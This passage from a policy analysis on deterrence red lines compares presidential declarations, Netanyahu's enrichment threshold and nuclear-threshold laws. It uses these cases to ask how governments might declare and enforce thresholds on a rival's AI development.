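Jimmy Carter was also reacting to a Soviet move, the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but he drew his line around the Persian Gulf. In his State of the Union address on 23 January 1980, he told Congress that the United States would treat an attempt by "any outside force" to control the region as an assault on its vital interests and would repel it "by any means necessary, including military force". At the time, the United States had few forces that could have done so. Within weeks the Pentagon set up a rapid deployment force, which became a permanent regional command in 1983.

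The Soviet Union never attacked the Gulf region. Instead, Leonid Brezhnev proposed in December 1980 that all outside powers agree to keep their forces out. Nobody has produced good evidence that Moscow had been planning an attack, so Carter may have deterred nothing. His declaration was still well made, because he specified who must not act, where, and how the United States would respond, and because an army crossing a border is easy to detect. By limiting the warning to "outside" forces, he also avoided an unwanted test of it when Iraq invaded Iran eight months after the declaration, since both countries were in the region.

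### Obama's answer about Syria

On 20 August 2012, a reporter in the White House briefing room asked Barack Obama whether he might use the military to secure Syria's chemical weapons. Obama had no prepared statement on the subject. He said his red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that crossing it "would change my calculus". He did not specify what quantity of weapons would cross the line or what he would do in response.

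Reports of small sarin attacks began within months. World Politics Review's *The Realist Prism* observed that the reports drew attention back to what the administration had said in 2012. In June 2013 the White House concluded that Bashar al-Assad's forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale, and it promised the rebels more help. On 21 August 2013, a year and a day after Obama's answer, a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by the American count.

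Obama prepared to strike Syria, but after the British parliament voted against taking part, he asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. "I didn't set a red line," he told reporters in Stockholm. "The world set a red line." Russia then proposed an alternative to a strike, and Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of them, though not everything it had. Its forces used sarin again in April 2017.

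People still argue about whether Obama's red line on Syria's chemical weapons was a failure. Removing most of the arsenal was arguably worth more than a few nights of bombing, and Assad is unlikely to have agreed to it without the threat. In *The Thick Red Line*, Lewis and Tertrais (2017) leave open whether the policy was wise, but they call its execution bungled and say it unnecessarily harmed relations with France, which had been ready to strike alongside the United States. The vagueness of the red line is the more useful warning for an AI threshold. A leader who said off the cuff that a rival's AI was becoming "too powerful" would invite small steps, as Obama did, and would have no agreed response ready for a large one.

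### Netanyahu's line on enriched uranium

Binyamin Netanyahu's speech to the UN General Assembly on 27 September 2012 is the closest precedent for a limit on a rival's AI development, because he drew a red line at a technical stage of Iran's nuclear programme, which had not yet produced a weapon.

About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by separating out the other atoms. Power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, Iran's medium-enriched uranium was just under 20 per cent, and a bomb normally needs about 90 per cent. The early steps take the most work. Centrifuges must remove about 965 of the original 1,000 atoms to reach 20 per cent, but only 27 more to reach 90 per cent. By the standard formula for separation work, enriching uranium to 5 per cent takes about two-thirds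 of the work needed for a bomb, and enriching it to 20 per cent takes nearly nine-tenths.

Netanyahu divided a nuclear bomb into gunpowder and a fuse in his 2012 speech to the UN (official transcript, *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*). The gunpowder is enriched uranium, which he said takes years to make in large plants that are "visible" and "still vulnerable". The fuse is the detonator, which he said Iran could build within months in a workshop the size of a classroom. Israel might never find the workshop, so he wanted the line drawn at the uranium. On a cartoon of a bomb, he drew a red line just before the point where Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium for one weapon. He said Iran would reach that point by the next spring or summer and would then be a few months or even weeks from having the bomb material. He took his figures from public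 reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

That is a good argument about where to put a line, but he gave no quantity. Analysts had to work out that he probably meant about 240 to 250 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges. He also didn't say that Israel would attack. He said that enrichment plants were the only nuclear sites "we can definitely see and credibly target", and left his listeners to infer the threat.

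Some news reports misstated Netanyahu's red line. Israel National News' *Netanyahu draws the line* reported that Iran would be attacked if it had enough uranium enriched to 90 per cent, a figure that does not appear in the transcript. His drawing did include "90%", but that marked progress toward a bomb, not the level of enrichment. The Forward's *Netanyahu Calls for ‘Clear Red Line’ on Iran* placed the line at nearly enough *highly* enriched uranium for a bomb. Both versions put the line a stage too late, so an Iranian official who relied on either would have thought that Iran could safely complete the stage Netanyahu wanted to stop. Declaring a line can also restrain the speaker. The Forward noted that Netanyahu seemed to be stepping back from any imminent attack, since he had just told the world that the danger point was months away.

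Iran did stay below the line. The IAEA's quarterly reports record how much medium-enriched gas it held.

| Report | Medium-enriched gas in stock (kg) | Change (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 91 | |
| November 2012 | 135 | +44 |
| February 2013 | 167 | +32 |
| May 2013 | 182 | +15 |
| August 2013 | 186 | +4 |
| November 2013 | 196 | +10 |

Growth in Iran's stockpile of medium-enriched uranium slowed sharply until August 2013 and picked up only a little after that, as one would expect if Iran's leaders were watching Netanyahu's line. They kept the stockpile down by converting some of the gas into a solid oxide to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. In an interim deal of November 2013, Iran agreed to stop making medium-enriched uranium and to dilute or convert what it had. Netanyahu called the deal a historic mistake, although it moved Iran well back from his line.

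It is unclear whether the speech caused the restraint. Iran had been converting gas before he spoke, and by August 2012 it had made 189 kilograms and kept only 91 as gas. Sanctions were cutting its oil income, American and Iranian officials were talking secretly in Oman, and in June 2013 Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who wanted a settlement. Any of these could explain the slowdown. The line also did not cover centrifuges, and Iran went from roughly 12,000 installed machines to about 19,000 in the same period, which would have reduced the time it needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

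The answer also depends on what one counts. Iran's total production of medium-enriched gas had reached 280 kilograms by February 2013, above the supposed limit, and the oxide could be turned back into gas with some effort. In April, Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said that Iran had crossed the line for all practical purposes. Netanyahu probably influenced the form in which Iran stored its uranium but had much less effect on how fast Iran advanced.

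The line did not last. The United States left the full nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran began making medium-enriched uranium again in January 2021. By early 2022 Iran held more of it than the 2012 limit, along with some uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but Israel did not openly attack its nuclear sites until June 2025. In between, *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024) urged Washington to examine how it could identify, declare and enforce a red line. In September 2026, *Trump to address U.N. General Assembly and meet with world leaders* (CBS News, 2026) described the US war with Iran as approaching its seventh month.

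### How red lines fare

Scholars of nuclear nonproliferation have found four weaknesses in red lines that a determined state can exploit. A line may be arbitrary, with nothing to distinguish it from a point slightly further on. It may be imprecise. It may be incomplete, so that the rival can reach the same goal by another route. Or the state that drew it may be unable to verify a violation. Obama's line was imprecise, and Netanyahu's was incomplete because it ignored the centrifuges. Carter's was the strongest by these criteria, as lines about territory often are.

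Tertrais has warned that an exact line can suggest that everything below it is allowed, and the Iranian figures fit his warning fairly well. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that the early effort to stop an Iranian bomb concentrated too much on setting a line, and that governments prefer to focus on things they can count rather than the harder question of what the other side wants. Governments would be tempted to do the same with AI, because they can estimate how many chips a rival has from trade data but have to guess whether the rival is aiming for superintelligence.

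Other critics object to how governments use red lines. The American Interest's *Why Red Lines Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* (2012) argues that the United States, Israel and others damaged their credibility with Tehran and with friends in the Gulf by repeatedly moving theirs. A commentary from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy considers a secret "sneakout" more likely than an open dash at inspected sites, and favors protecting inspectors' access over defending an arbitrary timetable.

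Singh (2012) argues instead in *Defining Our Red Lines* that red lines help diplomacy and prevent conflict because they show a cautious opponent where to stop. He considered Iran such an opponent because it had advanced carefully despite its bluster. His argument seems sound, but it implies that a line's success depends on the rival's temperament at least as much as on the line's wording.

Leaders mostly avoid setting a threshold by naming the final product they will not allow. Brewer and Miller, in *A Redline for Iran?*, quote Joe Biden's promise that Iran would "never get a nuclear weapon on my watch" and his envoy's warning about advances that came "too close for comfort". The promise is clear, but it leaves open the decisive question of when to act. "We will never let China build superintelligence" would be worse, because inspectors would find superintelligence harder to recognise than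 a nuclear weapon.

Timing puts a further constraint on any line. Suppose a rival needs w weeks to get from the line to the finished capability, the other government needs d weeks to detect the crossing, and it needs r weeks to decide and act. The line is useful only if

w > d + r

IAEA inspectors visited Iran's enrichment plants often, so they would have detected a crossing quickly, perhaps within two weeks. If Israel needed another four weeks to decide and strike, the red line had to leave more than six weeks before Iran could complete the last stage of enrichment. Netanyahu estimated that this stage would take a few months, or possibly a few weeks. That was close to the minimum, which is why he wanted to stop Iran before the stage began. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to take months to years, which might leave enough time to detect and respond to it. But if a rival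 hides the work well, detection could take longer than the recursion itself.

### A stand-in for enriched uranium

Netanyahu's division between fuse and gunpowder applies well to AI. The fuse is like a new algorithm, which a small team can develop in an ordinary office. The gunpowder is like computing power, which requires large buildings, imported chips and a lot of electricity. By his reasoning, a leader who wanted a credible AI line should draw it at computing power rather than algorithms.

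Both ways of measuring computing power have problems. One is to count the operations in a training run, which MIRI's draft treaty limits. A data centre with 100,000 H100-type chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40 per cent of top speed. It could use them all to train one enormous model or to answer customers' questions, and a satellite measuring its heat would show roughly the same picture in either case. An inspector can weigh a cylinder of uranium gas months after the centrifuges filled it, but operations leave nothing to weigh, and a chip that has just finished a forbidden training run looks exactly like one that has not.

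The trained model is the real counterpart of enriched uranium, and it is even harder to count. Engineers can copy it in hours and carry it out of the building on a few drives. Its size gives only a rough idea of what it can do.

The other measure is installed capacity, meaning how many chips a country has, how good they are, and where they are. This is probably the best candidate at present. Chips come from a handful of factories, and large sites show up on satellite images and are within reach of missiles. But a limit on chips is more like a limit on centrifuges than one on uranium, because it restricts how fast a rival could move without revealing what the rival has done. A rival could also rent chips abroad, smuggle them, or spread them over many smaller buildings.

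The amount of uranium-235 needed for a basic bomb stays the same from year to year, so Netanyahu could draw a fixed line for Iran. A president who defined a line for AI by computing power would have to keep moving it, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing that a given ability needs. Critics of the Iranian lines said that moving them repeatedly had ruined credibility.

Netanyahu could refer his listeners to the IAEA's public reports on Iran's uranium enrichment, but no international agency publishes quarterly figures on AI training runs. A leader who accused a rival of crossing an AI line would be asking the world to trust their own intelligence services, and many countries have been wary of doing that since the false American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2002 and 2003.

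### Trump at the United Nations and APEC

Trump spoke about AI to two international audiences in autumn 2026. Some of his remarks, taken alone, look like the start of a deterrence declaration.

Trump addressed the General Assembly on 22 September for about 37 minutes. Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts* counts 5,230 words. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) notes that no official White House transcript was available that day, and news outlets' versions of the remarks differed in places. This would have mattered a good deal if he had announced a threshold, because a rival would have wanted the exact wording within the hour.

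Trump told the UN that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China had signed the call. On the same occasion, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the two powers for a dialogue like the one between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War.

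The longest published extract is in *Trump* (2026), from the partisan American site RedState. In it, Trump says that whoever wins super intelligence "wins" and that the United States leads China "by a lot". Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* reports that he had posted much the same thing on social media the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues start from a similar belief that the winner could take everything, but they conclude that states will sabotage one another's projects, while Trump concluded that America should develop AI faster. He mentioned only domestic enforcement, saying that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely and that law enforcement would "rein things in" if necessary.

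Trump threatened other governments in the same speech. Tulsa Today's *President Trump At The UN* (2026) quotes his pledge that he would "never allow Iran to have a nuclear weapon". He also said that the United States would no longer let threats gain a foothold in the Western Hemisphere and would use military force there if necessary, which names a region and a response much as Carter did. According to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), he warned that he could annihilate Iran if it did not make peace. The forum did not inhibit him from issuing threats, but he chose not to issue one about Chinese AI.

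Trump's wording came closer to a deterrence threshold at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", and added, "we won't allow that to happen, frankly", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). "That" refers to regulation and other restraints on AI, although the second half of the sentence might be taken for a warning to China if quoted alone. He did not mention a rival's project or say what the United States would do to a government that promoted such rules.

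The rest of the passage fits this reading. In the preceding sentences, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that he credited Americans with inventing it. Xi, who chaired the meeting, had taken nearly the opposite position in a July speech, saying that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). Later on 19 November, talks between the two men produced the loosely worded Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

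Taken literally, "anything to control or stifle SI" could cover a foreign power's sabotage of American data centres to slow American AI, as well as regulation. A later administration could quote the sentence as an early warning against the kind of sabotage that MAIM predicts, and Chinese planners might reasonably keep it in mind. But that red line would protect American AI development from outside interference without limiting what China could build.

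## Legislation

An AI threshold written into law would last until the legislature repealed it, whereas a president could drop one announced in a speech a week later, and a successor could ignore it. Lawmakers can also order agencies to monitor whether the threshold has been crossed, fund the response and authorise force in advance. China and North Korea have both put deterrence thresholds into law, though neither concerns AI. The US Congress legislates on military AI every year, but it does not appear to have warned any foreign government of the consequences of taking AI development too far.

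### What lawmakers can and can't do well

In 2013, Bashar al-Assad would have had one less reason to doubt Barack Obama's threat to use force in Syria if Congress had already authorised force against governments that used chemical weapons. A law authorising sabotage or sanctions in advance could likewise make an AI deterrence threshold more credible.

Lawmakers are usually slow, and they find it hard to stay vague on purpose. Officials who must carry out a binding clause and companies that might break it both press for definitions, so that they know when it applies. Lawmakers can avoid this by leaving the decision to someone else. In the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, Congress declared that any non-peaceful attempt to settle Taiwan's future would be of "grave concern" to the United States. The act, which is part of the basis for American ambiguity over Taiwan, left the president and Congress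 to decide on a response when the time came.

Much depends on the type of clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes examples of each main type in one law, the annual defence policy act. The AI clauses in the last column are invented.

| Type of clause | Legal effect | Example from the fiscal 2026 act | Invented AI version |
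|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or command | Officials must obey, though the law may allow waivers | The Pentagon may not use models from DeepSeek | "The president shall impose sanctions on any state that runs an intelligence recursion." |
| Statement of policy | Sets out a national position, usually without ordering a specific act | The United States will oppose the misuse of commercial spyware | "It is the policy of the United States to treat a foreign recursion as a grave threat." |
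| Sense of Congress | Gives an opinion that binds nobody | Governments need to buy and use spyware responsibly | "It is the sense of Congress that the president should warn China against a recursion." |
| Reporting duty | Officials must write a report, but nobody has to act on it | An annual report on a board that protects key defence sites | "The secretary shall report on the signs of a foreign recursion." |

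Only the first hypothetical clause would threaten a rival with a definite consequence. The second resembles the Taiwan Relations Act and could count as a vague deterrence declaration. Foreign governments can safely ignore most "sense of Congress" clauses. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of amendments to the fiscal 2027 defence bill, includes one such clause on the alliance with Britain and Australia and another on naming a warship the USS Phoenix.

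### Thresholds in Chinese and North Korean law

China's National People's Congress passed the Anti-Secession Law on 14 March 2005, by 2,896 votes to none, with two abstentions. Article 8 provides for "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan in any of three situations:

- separatists cause Taiwan's secession in fact, under whatever name
- a major incident occurs that would lead to secession
- the possibilities for peaceful reunification are completely exhausted.

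The law commits Beijing to much less than it first seems to. Its third condition is the vaguest, because Beijing alone would judge when peaceful means had run out. In the official English translation the state "shall" use non-peaceful means, but the Chinese verb, 得, can also mean "may". Article 8 leaves the decision to the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which need only report promptly to the legislature's standing committee.

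North Korea's law of 8 September 2022 covers more situations. Its predecessor, from 2013, reserved nuclear weapons for repelling and answering an attack by a hostile nuclear power. Article 6 of the new law permits their use in five cases:

- an attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction has begun or looks imminent
- an attack of any kind on the leadership or the nuclear command has begun or looks imminent
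- a deadly attack on important strategic targets has begun or looks imminent
- North Korea needs to use them to stop a war from spreading or dragging on, or to seize the initiative
- some other catastrophic crisis threatens the state or its people and leaves no alternative.

Under Article 3 of the North Korean law, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered the command system. An AI-enabled cyberattack on that system could arguably meet the second condition in Article 6. The law may therefore already cover one enemy use of AI, but it does not cover the training of a powerful model.

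Neither government needed a law to make these threats, and neither had to bargain for the votes, so foreign observers can infer little from the votes about how determined the leaders are. But a law is evidence that the position is more than one leader's mood, and it gives officers legal cover to act. It also makes retreat more embarrassing, because the leader would be abandoning a position the whole state had formally endorsed. Kim Jong Un told his assembly that the 2022 law had made the country's nuclear status irreversible.

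Putting a threshold into law can also cause diplomatic damage. The Anti-Secession Law set off mass protests in Taipei and helped lead the European Union to shelve its plan to lift an arms embargo on China. A speech might have provoked a milder reaction.

Both laws followed earlier declarations. China had listed three similar conditions in a white paper in February 2000, including an indefinite refusal by Taiwan to negotiate. Kim had said at a military parade in April 2022 that his nuclear forces had a second mission besides preventing war. If Beijing put an AI threshold into law, its leaders would probably have announced it first.

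### When Congress set thresholds for nuclear programmes

The best American precedents for an AI development threshold are two laws against the spread of nuclear weapons. Both specified a technical achievement by a foreign country and set a penalty for it.

Under the Pressler Amendment of 1985, Pakistan could receive American military and economic aid only if the president certified each year that it did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept certifying this while they needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, even after the head of its enrichment programme, A. Q. Khan, hinted in a 1987 interview that it had a bomb. Bush stopped in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left. The law ended aid automatically without certification, but it still let the president decide when to treat Pakistan as having a nuclear device.

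In 1994 Congress chose a more visible threshold, the detonation of a nuclear device. The Glenn Amendment imposed sweeping sanctions on any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that crossed it. India tested in May 1998 and Pakistan did so within weeks. Bill Clinton imposed the sanctions on both, but by July Congress had exempted food exports to protect American wheat sales, and in October it let him waive most of the rest. George W. Bush lifted the remaining sanctions after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help again.

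India and Pakistan crossed a clear line set in law, and the penalties took effect. Both apparently thought a nuclear deterrent was worth the sanctions. A government that expected superintelligence to decide its future would have even more reason to accept them. An AI law would also lack the 1994 law's convenient trigger, because seismographs can record a nuclear test but not a recursion. A president would have to certify a recursion from intelligence reports, and would be as free to ignore the evidence as Reagan and Bush were with Pakistan.

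### US law on military AI since 2023

American lawmakers first tried to restrain their own country's weapons. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on any autonomous weapon that could launch a nuclear weapon or choose its targets without meaningful human control. The bill was a pledge of restraint backed by a spending ban, and it would have bound later presidents too, but Congress never enacted it.

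Congress included a statement of policy on AI and nuclear weapons in the fiscal 2025 defence act, which Joe Biden signed in December 2024, about five weeks after he and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is weaker than a funding ban, but it put part of the American position on human control into a statute, which the Lima readouts could not do.

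A year later, Congress addressed rivals' AI in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Section 1535 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, under the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the annual defence bill.

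The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI and assess how adversaries might use AI, "including any pursuit or development" of AGI. It must also develop options and "counter-artificial intelligence strategies" to defend against adversaries' use of advanced AI. The law requires defences only against use, though the committee may also recommend a response to adversaries' development of AGI.

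The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part, but can put sensitive material in a classified annex. Donald Trump's Super Intelligence Force will probably report at about the same time. The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027.

Congress left AGI undefined in the final text. An earlier version had covered systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks", according to Kraus. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, under which AGI would match people at *any* task. The difference between "most" and "any" could amount to years of development. A country trying to stay below a threshold would need a precise definition, even though a study committee can work without one.

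Other parts of the fiscal 2026 act deal more directly with sabotage and deterrence. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, Section 6601 orders the National Security Agency to write guidance for protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this threat, and Congress responded to it with security advice. Section 1543 requires a study of how to raise the cost of cyberattacks on critical defence infrastructure. This is deterrence in the ordinary sense, but it concerns attacks rather than a rival's research.

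### The AGI Preparedness Initiative

Some members wanted closer study of China. John Moolenaar, then chairman of the House committee on competition with China, proposed a Pentagon initiative on the subject in August 2025 (Moolenaar (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*). Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, went much further in June 2026, proposing an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer (Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

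Harrigan defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts in a wide variety of fields, including cyber offence, research and self-improvement. The chief AI officer would divide AGI into tiers for internal use, according to what matters most for national security. The abilities to consider include advanced research "for producing increasingly powerful artificial intelligence", which is close to the intelligence recursion. Officials would run war games on possible AI crises and write plans for responding to them. Within a year, they would also have to plan how to work the findings into the armed forces' contingency plans.

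A separate group of analysts would track China's progress toward AGI. They would keep a classified database of Chinese military AI programmes, listing key people, supply-chain weaknesses and estimates of when each capability might arrive. They would also look for vulnerabilities in adversaries' AI systems that the United States could exploit to keep its military advantage. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as preparation for sabotage, although Harrigan does not propose any.

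The initiative would give the Pentagon much of what it needs to set a threshold, including tiered definitions, people to watch for a crossing and plans for responding to one. But the tiers would be internal and most of the assessments secret, so they could not deter China. The response plans also focus on working with American developers and data-centre operators during a crisis, and the text does not commit the United States to act against a foreign project.

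Another clause, which could alarm Beijing more, would require the chief AI officer to assess whether the Pentagon should run its own centralised, highly secure project to build AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* implies that this is the kind of project rivals would most want to sabotage. The amendment could end up encouraging China to set a threshold for the United States.

The House adopted the amendment by voice vote in July, as part of a package with dozens of others. The House Republican Cloakroom lists it as number 153 and describes it as giving priority to tracking Chinese AI and preparing to counter adversaries' AI. That brief description fits the June text, though members often revise amendments before a vote.

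### The fiscal 2027 bill in early December

Harrigan's provision is not yet law. Ripon Advance's *Rounds cheers committee passage of 2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the bill on 5 June. On 30 June the House rejected the terms for debating its version by 224 votes to 198, then accepted new terms three weeks later by 214 to 211, according to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8800* (2026). The House passed the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk reports that on 14 July Senate Democrats had blocked debate because of the war with Iran and the size of the defence budget.

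Staff from the two chambers began to reconcile the bills in September anyway. In mid-November the law firm Holland & Knight still thought enactment likely, but probably only after negotiators had removed or changed many partisan House provisions, according to its note for Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise. The negotiators had still not released the final text in early December, though people familiar with the talks expected it within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Harrigan's provision could therefore survive, shrink or disappear. If Congress does not finish before the new members take their seats in January, the bill dies and the new Congress must start again.

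Most of the public argument has been about chips. House and Senate leaders have approved three measures for inclusion:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell and restrict remote access to them.
- The Match Act would tighten controls on chip-making tools, with American pressure on allies to follow.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or monitor stocks of them.

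Reports differ on how long the first ban would last. Eastland gives at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the updated bill as a permanent ban.

These measures could slow Chinese AI considerably, but they are not deterrent threats. A deterrent threat has to leave the rival a way to avoid the penalty, and the chip bans would apply whatever China's laboratories did. Congress could turn the bans into a threat by making them conditional, such as by easing them if China admitted inspectors or extending them to more chips if China began a recursion. The tracking rule might also help with detection, because monitoring a threshold based on computing power requires some record of where the chips are, but it would miss chips made in China.

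### The nearest thing to a foreign AI threshold

No enacted law or pending bill appears to state a point in a foreign country's AI development at which the United States would act against that country. Neither Section 1535 nor Harrigan's amendment does so. The final defence bill has not been published and will probably run to many hundreds of pages, so it could contain a little-noticed clause of this kind, though a threat to China would be hard to keep quiet.

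The Treasury restricts American investment in companies from countries such as China if they develop AI systems trained with more than certain amounts of computing. The fiscal 2026 act gave the department clear statutory authority to change those rules, Kraus explains. In the 2024 regulations, the investment ban for general-purpose systems starts at 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would outlaw training. But the ban applies to American investors. A Chinese company that trains a larger model loses access to some American money but can look for funds elsewhere, and the US government has not told China that a training run of that size would be intolerable.

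A bill about American companies may supply more useful wording. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, which is close to the intelligence recursion. Regulators would then need a working definition of a recursion, and auditors would learn how to recognise one. A later president could use that definition in a threshold for other countries, and would be better able to answer the charge that Washington was demanding restraint only from others.

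### Could Congress go first?

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote. The new majority has reasons to act on AI and little loyalty to Trump's policy, but so far its members have mostly promised investigations of Nvidia, the administration and the AI companies, and rules for domestic developers. No prominent member seems to have called for a warning to China about its AI laboratories.

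Congress could order the Pentagon to write a strategy that contains an AI threshold. It could also withhold money until the strategy arrived, as it did in the fiscal 2026 act with a programme for linking military command systems. The executive would still choose the wording, and could comply with a sentence too general to deter anyone or put the actual threshold in a classified annex. Presidents also regularly claim, when they sign a bill, that Congress can't dictate what they tell foreign governments. If the Pentagon did publish a clear threshold, the declaration would appear in the strategy that the law required.

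Congress could avoid this by writing the threshold into the law itself as a statement of policy, as it did for Taiwan in 1979. If the president signed the law, the statement would probably count as a US government declaration. If Congress overrode a veto, Beijing would know that the president, who would have to order the response, had opposed the threat. Trump opposes limits on AI, so he seems unlikely to sign unless the clause restrained only China.

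A disaster could speed up legislation. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress voted to authorise force against those responsible, including those who had harboured the attackers. But George W. Bush had already told the country, on the evening of the attacks, that he would make no distinction between the terrorists and those who harboured them.

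## Who would declare first, and in which form

A government can also keep its threshold out of speeches, strategy papers and laws, and act when a rival crosses it. Israel has done something like this over nuclear reactors, and the United States partly did so over cyberattacks. A forecast of the first AI declaration should therefore include the possibility that no government makes one.

### Osirak, Deir ez-Zor and the Geneva list

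On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel explained the raid the next day in an announcement reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). Israel's sources expected the reactor to start running in July or September. After that, Israel argued, bombing it would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad, so no Israeli government could have done it. The announcement ended by setting out a general rule that Israel would "under no circumstances" let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against its people. A few days later Prime Minister Menachem Begin told CBS that the raid would be "a precedent for every future government in Israel", according to The Jerusalem Post. The rule became known as the Begin Doctrine.

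Begin had been privately warning Washington, rather than Baghdad, for nearly a year. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* describes how he summoned the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, on 17 July 1980 and asked the Carter administration to stop enriched uranium from reaching Iraq before it was "too late". Lewis told Washington to expect Israeli action, probably within six months. Ronald Reagan's incoming team lost or dismissed Lewis's reports, and Begin probably took its silence for consent. Iraq seems to have known of the danger anyway. A British document in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation quotes an Iraqi claim, apparently from 1980, that Israel had warned it would try to destroy the reactor by any means available. But Israel does not seem to have published a limit that Iraq could have stayed below.

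Israel bombed a suspected reactor near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007. It censored press reports and did not formally confirm the attack until 21 March 2018, according to DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* (2018). When it did, the military chief, Gadi Eizenkot, said the raid's "message" was that Israel would not allow "capabilities that threaten Israel's existence" (quoted in The New Arab's *Israel admits to 2007 strike on Syria nuclear reactor*). The intelligence minister, Israel Katz, described the targets as "Syria then, and Iran today" (quoted in The World's *Israel admits 2007 strike on Syria reactor, warns Iran about nukes*, 2018).

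Joe Biden combined a public warning with private details when he met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June 2021. Hackers had recently shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American east coast. In The White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021), Biden says he gave Putin a list of 16 "specific entities" in critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack. He did not publish the list, and both leaders denied that anyone had issued threats, as The Moscow Times (2021) reported. But he vowed to answer an attack on those targets with America's "significant" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Biden says he warned Putin on cyberattacks, Navalny's health* (2021). S&P Global (2021) reported that he asked Putin to imagine criminals in Florida or Maine attacking the pipelines from Russia's oil fields.

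The list was probably not much of a secret, because a presidential directive had publicly designated 16 sectors of critical infrastructure in 2013, and Biden said the 16 on his list came from US policy. The list's effect is hard to judge. Less than three weeks later, a Russian-speaking criminal group attacked customers of the software company Kaseya, and Biden telephoned Putin about it.

### Reasons to warn privately or stay silent

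Amos Yadlin flew in the 1981 raid and ran Israeli military intelligence during the 2007 one. In *The Begin Doctrine*, an essay for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, he argues that Israel's silence in 2007 gave Bashar al-Assad "room for denial". Assad did not have to retaliate, or even complain, because nobody had publicly humiliated him. Israeli leaders had planned to stay silent in 1981 too, but Begin claimed the raid, apparently because an election was coming.

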